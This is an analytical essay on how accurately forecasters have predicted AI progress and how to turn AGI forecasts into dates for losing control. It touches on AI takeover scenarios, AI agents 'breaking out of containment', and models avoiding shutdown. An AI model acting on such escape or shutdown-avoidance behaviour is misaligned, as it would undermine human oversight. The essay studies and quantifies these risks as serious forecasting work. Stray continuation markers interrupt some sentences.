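On 798 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, the community prediction was slightly worse at longer ranges, scoring about 0.17 compared with 0.15 for forecasts made less than a year ahead (lower is better).

Long-range forecasts can score better than short-range ones, probably because people ask different questions about the distant future, rather than because distant events are easier to predict. For example, forecasts on whether a bill will pass this month might score 0.20 a month ahead and 0.10 a week ahead, where lower is better. Forecasts on whether Norway will still be a monarchy in ten years might score 0.04 at the start and 0.01 with a year left. Accuracy falls with range on both questions, but when the forecasts are pooled, the ten-year forecast scores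 better than the one made a week ahead.

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, separated these effects using data from the same two sites. Across all forecasts, range had almost no correlation with the Brier score (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Questions that stayed open longer received slightly more accurate forecasts, although on Metaculus the difference could easily be chance. But among forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the resolution were generally more accurate on both sites. This last comparison is the most useful for judging how much to trust an early forecast on a particular question.

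niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead people can see before they do no better than chance. Depending on the method, the answer was anything from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, so these data can't settle it.

The same selection problem affects a result from Open Philanthropy, whose staff attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in at least two more European countries by a given date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 predictions that had come due and found no clear relationship between how far ahead staff were predicting and how accurate they were. The overall Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

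Few of these were long-range forecasts. Of the 2,850 predictions the staff had made by then, about half were for no more than two years ahead and only 13% were for four years or more. The staff usually scored their own predictions, and hundreds of overdue ones had no score yet. Prieto suggests that staff may avoid long-range predictions that seem too hard. They may also choose ones where time matters less, such as whether a research project will produce a publication, which depends more on how many steps the project involves than on how many years it takes.

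People asking about irreversible AI milestones can't switch to an easier question in this way, so a better guide for them is a tournament in which the organisers choose the questions. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy includes results from one such tournament, the Good Judgment Project. It measures accuracy by how often forecasters gave the correct answer a probability above 50%. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better, and they were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer ranges, but most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

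In the Rethink Priorities data, events on both sites happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap was larger for longer-range forecasts, which could directly affect forecast dates for AI milestones. A correction fitted to half of the PredictionBook data would lower a 50% forecast to 45% if it was made less than a year ahead, and to 32% if made more than five years ahead. The analysis presents the correction as a rough description of the error and doesn't recommend applying it to new forecasts. One possible cause of the error is that people write questions about striking changes, then find it hard to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen.

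Todd compared recent forecasts with actual AI progress and found that when the forecasts were wrong, they were mostly too late. It would therefore be unwise to move the popular AI dates later because of the bias on PredictionBook, which would make those dates too early if it also affected questions about AI.

There are also very few resolved questions at the ranges that matter most. In one tally of Metaculus questions, 1,463 had a community prediction from a month before they resolved, but only eight had one from five years before. The average score on those eight was 0.278, worse than predicting 50% every time would have scored. With so few questions, two or three surprises would be enough to produce that average.

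### How little a small record proves

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 10% chance. If that is correct, the probability that four or fewer of them happen is

Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 4,

which is about 96%. If the true chance of each event is 20%, the probability of seeing four or fewer is still 63%. A forecaster who understates every risk by half will therefore usually end up with a record that looks fine.

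Suppose an observer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 10% or 20%, then learns that four or fewer events happened. Their confidence in the lower rate should rise to only 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.63), or about 60%. The exact number of events is more informative. Their confidence should rise to 68% if they learn that two events happened, and fall to 29% if they learn that four did.

A larger record makes it easier to tell a true rate of 10% from one of 20%. With 100 independent events, the chance that 14 or fewer happen is 93% if the true rate is 10% and 8% if it is 20%. Someone checking ten-year forecasts this way would need 100 unrelated questions and would have to wait ten years for the answers.

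Forecasts of rarer events are harder to check. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent events a 1% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 82%. If the true figure is 5%, the chance is still 36%. Experts and superforecasters disagree about the risk of extinction from AI by much more than a factor of five, and nobody has 20 similar events to check their forecasts against.

All these calculations assume that the events are independent, and questions about technology usually aren't. Forecasts made in 2015 on many different subjects went wrong together when the pandemic arrived. In the same way, questions about translation software, self-driving cars and automated coding all depend partly on how quickly computing gets cheaper and how well neural networks work. If *n* questions have the same chance of happening and an average correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, they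 tell an observer about as much about that chance as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions would. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is about four. In the extreme case where all 20 happen or none do, the probability that none happens is 90% if the forecaster's 10% is correct and 80% if the true figure is 20%, so a clean record would hardly distinguish the two. Anyone publishing a track record on AI could help readers by grouping the questions that depend on the same developments and reporting how many groups there are, as well as how many questions.

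## How well forecasters have predicted AI

Since 2021, most forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. Their largest errors were about mathematics, and they also underestimated programming scores and the revenue of AI companies. But people who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now were right, and several famous, bolder predictions by company leaders were wrong.

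From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both predicted scores that were much too low. In the second year, machine-learning researchers became better calibrated, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

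### The first XPT results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. Four of the outcomes were about what AI could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to them.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
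| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Comparing the groups' average probabilities favours the experts' view of AI by about 2.5 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and 2 in 1,000 for the experts, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

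Some of the experts' advantage on AI may reflect optimism about technology in general, because they were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

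Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. On questions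 like these, past data are probably a better guide than one expert's opinion.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

### A survey of people who expected powerful AI soon

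A group that assumed AI would progress fast predicted benchmark results much better. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) summarises a survey of 421 people, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents came from social media and AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed their forecasts. Almost three-quarters of respondents said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually no more than five years of it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

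The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The last column shows the share of those ranges that contained it.

| Quantity | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
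| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

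On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the respondents' ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share they had intended. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that they were well calibrated, because fewer than half of them gave ranges, and five related benchmarks in a single year are a small sample however many people forecast them.

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the errors largely cancelled out. The later forecasts were too high perhaps because the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI's best measurement of the same model was 18.7%.

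Respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They argued that AI companies were competing for high scores on it and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and isn't sure why progress fell short of the forecasts. On Cybench, many respondents did not extend the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing results that would make their models look dangerous.

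The median forecast for annualised revenue, which scales up a company's latest sales to a full year, was only about half the actual figure. This was partly because the organisers gave respondents a starting figure based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, rather than the correct end-of-year figure of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8 times in a year. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

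The organisers also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and 65% for the same change in model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to avoid being shut down. Both happened. They gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because they doubted that a chatbot could give much help to people with little training. That rise also happened. The average Brier score on these three questions was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

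### LEAP's forecasts for 2026 and beyond

LEAP's panelists answered later than the people in the AI Digest survey but expected less of AI in mathematics. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and most panelists predicted less, but AI had reached about 40% by the end of 2025. In Murphy and colleagues' results, the median expert expected 75% for 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts predicted 90% or more, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

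The table sets the panel's forecasts beside Todd's.

| Quantity | Panel's median | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% (experts) | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
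| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (for the leading companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

The programming result probably overstates how much AI improved, although the forecast was still much too low. On one version of the test, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, while four earlier models had each solved only one. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results pointed out that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them. The best single model's score therefore rose from one to five, but the number of problems that AI as a whole could solve rose only from three to five.

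The time-horizon forecast went out of date before the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, starting from a best result of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to the panel's forecast for December. Panelists had also estimated when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. Reaching eight hours from the Mythos result would take about 1.4 more doublings. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

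Forecasters underestimated the share of work that AI would assist with by the end of 2025, but they may have overestimated how fast that share would grow. Most panelists expected 4%, and Todd gives the actual share as 5.7%. The institute had shown panelists a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study, so someone who answered 4% was predicting that the share would double. The later version of the study put the share at about 4.1% in November 2024, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. If the later figure is right, the share grew by only about 40%.

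In October 2026 Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The gap between experts and superforecasters is less clear on LEAP, where Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed. Superforecasters there now expect AI to do eight-hour tasks sooner than experts do.

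Todd also graded his own forecasts. Of his formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low. He judges that about three of his less formal predictions from March 2025 were on track and three or four were too slow. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and a less sympathetic judge might have graded some of the informal ones differently. But he reports his misses in detail, and the benchmark scores he relies on are public.

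He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps rather than equal ratios. On a steady trend, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% would later double from 10% to 20%, not rise to 12%. Using ratios doesn't work near the top of the scale, where scores can't keep doubling, but it would have helped on FrontierMath. Extending a trend can still be a good way to forecast AI, as it was on the XPT, if the forecaster picks the right trend and scale.

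### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences took part in a survey. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%.

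OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both versions of that problem, with and without an outside force acting on the fluid, and the Riemann hypothesis among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic completed the Riemann proof on 20 November with the company's internal models. Sixteen months earlier, the most prominent AI result in mathematics was a gold medal in a contest for school students.

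The researchers' median date of 2054 was about 28 years too late, but they may still have given 2026 some chance. If they saw the chance as the same every year, 50% over 30 years implies about 4% by September 2026. On the same assumption, LEAP's 60% by 2040 implies about 6% in the first year. The two groups would therefore have been about equally surprised, even though their forecasts of 2054 and 2040 look far apart. Todd gave a similar probability directly, 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

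LEAP's panelists had seen evidence on both sides. Those with high forecasts often mentioned that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. A panelist with a low forecast quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of them. Panelists could reasonably have trusted the Clay president, a mathematician, over Hassabis, a businessman, but doing so would have made their forecasts worse. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a prediction similar to Hassabis's, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

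A question's wording also affects when it resolves. In June 2026, 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge's work with Claude might fail the first condition, and a journal can take years to publish. The LEAP question required only substantial help from AI, so the September proof settled it.

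### Where caution did better

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP and employment by 2026, and so far they have been right. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues described the overall effect on employment as small, though they cited some evidence that employers were hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI.

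An analysis for Open Philanthropy found a similar division in a Metaculus tournament on AI that offered cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of published research and, by a smaller margin, economic indicators. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem was about a third of what the AI Digest respondents expected. People who follow AI closely may assume that everyone else will soon be thinking about it.

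Older forecasts by researchers look better than the recent ones on mathematics. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with events in the year after ChatGPT appeared and judged the predictions "just right" overall. By then AI was writing school essays but still hadn't mastered folding laundry or the video game Angry Birds. A forecasting group can therefore have a good record for six years and then miss badly when progress speeds up.

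Company leaders have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions as settled by 4 September. Only the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 had come true. Three of the four failed predictions came from company leaders. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a prediction about AI agents joining the workforce. The fourth came from the scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.

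Five predictions is a small sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than average. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. Todd allowed for delays and reached a more favorable verdict. He found that when company leaders promised something in six months, readers would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months. The leaders' biggest claims are still unresolved, because their dates for human-level or superhuman AI mostly fall between 2026 and 2029.

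*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, has a similar record. According to Todd, AI has progressed at 70–90% of the speed it described. At 80%, a development projected to take two years would take two and a half. Yet revenue was higher than even *AI 2027* projected. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

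### Should every AI date move earlier?

Forecasts about AI, including those for irreversible milestones, are not necessarily all too late. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a simple example of judging long-range forecasts by the accuracy of short-range ones, and calls the inference naive. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030, so by this reasoning AI would be roughly on track to reach human level in 2030.

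People in the survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. So even if accurate benchmark forecasts were a sign of accurate dates, these results would give little reason to prefer either group's dates.

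Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who differ partly over how much benchmarks reveal about real work. For example, the problems in RE-Bench are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas research at an AI company involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Revenue is better evidence than benchmark scores that customers find AI useful, and it has grown faster than nearly anyone expected, which counts against Erdil's view. But high revenue doesn't mean that people have lost control of AI.

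Scoring only resolved questions can also exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. Suppose forecasters are perfectly calibrated and give each of ten milestones a median date of 2030. By the end of 2026, perhaps two have happened. Both came before their median date and the other eight are still open, so scoring only the resolved questions would suggest that every forecast was too late. The Millennium Prize question has this problem. Forecasters were also mostly too low on questions about a score on a fixed date, which don't have this problem, so they did underestimate progress, but by less than a list of early milestones suggests.

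The misses are also correlated, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, task time horizon and the Millennium problems all depend on the same models and the same acceleration in progress after 2024. If ten such questions had a pairwise correlation of 0.6, they would provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent questions. These misses are good evidence that people misjudged recent progress, but weak evidence that people always misjudge AI in the same direction.

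Forecasters have already adjusted their views. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the average superforecaster's answer had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06. If a forecaster has already moved a date from 2040 to 2033 because of the mathematics results, a reader who takes off another seven years for the same results is counting them twice. Forecasters can also overcorrect, as those who forecast FrontierMath just after o3 did.

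For loss of control, the size of any correction depends on what the forecaster expects to happen between capable AI and the milestone. Someone who expected AI to automate research in 2036, and any loss of control to follow four years later, should move from 2040 to 2034 if the automation now looks likely in 2030. For the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, whose median date for AI displacing people was 2450, a six-year shift would make no practical difference. An earlier date also doesn't settle how likely loss of control is to ever happen. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it may also alarm governments enough that they act.

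In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named signs that should come before an AI takeover and that would make it time to panic. AI agents would break out of containment and hack websites together, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium problems. He thinks those signs have now appeared, and he objects to people who respond by choosing a new sign and promising to reconsider when that one comes.

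He is right about anyone who treated a proof of a Millennium Prize problem as the warning sign. They committed in advance to changing their minds substantially, and they would need a better reason than hindsight to keep their old forecast now. Someone who never thought mathematics had much to do with control has less to revise. But the agents that break out of containment are harder for that person to dismiss, because they are direct evidence about whether people can contain an AI.

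## Turning the answers into dates and keeping them current

By November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had published a forecast of very powerful AI centred on 2027. Metaculus users' forecast centred on 2033, and that of LEAP's experts on 2050. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

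| Forecaster | Event | Assumption | Date of forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | None | June 2026 | November 2026 to March 2032 | June 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes four harder tests, including a robot assembly task | None | June 2026 | March 2029 to June 2041 | February 2033 |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | This happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2039 to 2065 | 2050 |
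| LEAP superforecasters | The same | The same | April–May 2026 | – | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | – | 2027 |

### Which differences are about the world?

An AI could become a superhuman researcher well before it met LEAP's definition of AGI, because it would need to be good at only one kind of work. A fairer comparison for LEAP's AGI is another of the AI Futures Project's milestones, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

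TED-AI has to be more capable than LEAP's AGI, which doesn't have to match the very best experts. But LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a limited cost and convince most of the panel. A company might keep a powerful system to itself for a while, so these extra conditions could add a few years, but they are unlikely to add twenty.

The forecasts also come from different months. LEAP's survey closed in May, six months before METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. That estimate was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates. In April, Eli Lifland's median for an easier milestone, the automation of coding, was mid-2030, so his date for a superhuman researcher has probably moved at least two and a half years earlier. If LEAP's experts moved their dates by as much, their median would still be in the late 2040s. They might move further, since their later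 dates leave more room to move.

Forecasts can depend as much on who makes them as on the question asked. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares two groups of superforecasters who used the same definition of AGI as the stricter Metaculus question. The XPT's superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by the late 2040s. Samotsvety, a team whose members had studied AI much more closely, gave it about 28% by 2030. Some of the gap may reflect news, because the XPT group answered in 2022 and Samotsvety in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. But Samotsvety is also a self-selected group of people who think AI is important.

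LEAP's superforecasters expect AI to do eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, but don't expect AGI until 2047. The AI Futures Project thinks automated research could take AI from the first milestone to the second very quickly. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will progress, so rewording the questions would not resolve the difference.

### What moved the AI Futures Project to 2027

METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it contributes a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

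They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty about the model's settings. Extending a graph of the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. They also reran their model and kept only the runs that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027.

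These methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on a few months of information from one company. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed an important test, and the team hasn't settled on why it failed.

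An older method is to compare the pace of real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, described AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July the estimate was nearer 75%, which would put them between August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected some further delay because computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

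The title of the scenario *AI 2027* also led people to confuse the most likely year for AGI with the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total reaches only 47% by the end of 2029, so the median is in 2030.

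### What LEAP's dates imply

The experts gave their dates on the assumption that the panel recognises AGI before 2100. The median expert thought this 80% likely, so the overall chance of recognition by a given date is the experts' conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
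| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057, seven years later than the headline date.

This calculation is approximate, because the median of several products can differ from the product of the medians. These three imaginary experts show how large the error could be.

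| Expert | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 10% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' overall forecasts is 10%. Multiplying medians would give the exact answer if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, because the same person would be the median each time. LEAP is probably closer to that case, since people who are confident that AGI will come also tend to expect it sooner. The institute could check by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median.

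The range from 2039 to 2065 also reflects a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out much of the disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts. A range that included both would be wider and start earlier.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

Organisers can ask how likely AGI is by 2036, 2046 and 2076, or in which years the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with a consistent view would give answers that imply the same dates either way. But in surveys that randomly assigned AI researchers to one form or the other, those given fixed years tended to give answers that implied later dates.

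One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 50% suggests that it will. Someone who doubts this has to write "never" or a very distant year, and many people may instead pick a year that sounds reasonable. When the question gives the year, a doubtful respondent can give a low percentage.

LEAP partly avoids this problem by asking separately whether AGI will come at all. But it then asks for years at fixed probabilities, so its dates may be earlier than if it had asked for probabilities at fixed years. The institute could test this by asking a random half of the panel for the chance of AGI by 2050. If they said 25% instead of 40%, the published date would partly reflect the question format.

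Small changes to the event can have an even larger effect. In a 2023 survey described by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave only a 20% chance that AI could automate every occupation by 2079, although occupations are made up of tasks. Perhaps they expected people to keep some jobs, such as the priesthood, for reasons other than ability. They also gave a 25% chance of the "every task" milestone by the early 2030s, but a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Those two answers are hard to reconcile, which suggests that many respondents answered each question without thinking about the others.

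A careful organiser would therefore use both forms of the question, show forecasters what their answers imply, and let them revise. If someone gives 2050 as their median but also gives a 25% chance by 2050, the answers conflict, and only the forecaster can decide which to change.

### From an AGI date to a point of no return

When AGI will arrive and when humans will lose control are separate questions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several things people might mean by a timeline, including the time until AI takes over AI research, until a point of no return, until a visible takeover and until everyone is dead. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

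Converting one date into the other takes two more estimates. One is the lead time *L*, the number of years by which the point of no return comes before AGI. It is negative if the point comes afterwards. The other is *q*, the chance that events go irreversibly wrong, given that AGI arrives. If *A*(*Y*) is the chance of AGI by year *Y*, the chance of passing the point of no return by then is

*q* × *A*(*Y* + *L*).

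As an illustration, take LEAP's overall chances of AGI, a lead time of three years and a *q* of 20%. The chance of passing the point of no return is then 0.2 × 20% = 4% by 2036, 8% by 2047 and 12% by 2062. It never reaches 50%, so there is no median date to report. A headline giving 2047 as the point of no return, three years before LEAP's 2050, would make an 8% chance sound like a prediction.

The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the chance by 2040. The starting value is 5.5%, because LEAP's figures imply about a 27% chance of AGI by 2043.

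| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2043 | 10% | 2% | 80% | 16% |
| Lead time | 5 years after AGI | 2.8% | 10 years before AGI | 8% |
| Chance that events go irreversibly wrong | 1% | 0.3% | 50% | 13.6% |

The chance that events go wrong affects the results most, with the highest result fifty times the lowest. The sceptics and the worried group in Rosenberg and colleagues' project gave probabilities of catastrophe that differed by more than a hundredfold, so the range of inputs is not exaggerated. Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would do little to settle that disagreement.

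Timing matters more for nearer deadlines. The same starting inputs give about a 2% chance of passing the point of no return by 2030, if LEAP's probability before 2039 is spread evenly across years. Someone who thought AGI was 90% likely by 2033 would get 18%. Someone who thought the point of no return came five years after AGI would get zero, since AGI would have needed to arrive by 2025.

The formula leaves out some important possibilities. AI that is good at persuasion could end people's influence without AGI, so a full estimate needs a separate allowance for such routes. AGI might also be more dangerous if it comes early, before safety research has caught up, in which case *q* should be higher for early dates. The lead time also depends on whose options are disappearing. A government might be able to shut down data centres for longer than a safety researcher can influence how companies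 train their models.

Forecasters don't always give all three estimates. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. "Potential" could mean 5% or 50%, and the people deciding how to respond would need to know which.

### The 10% date or the median?

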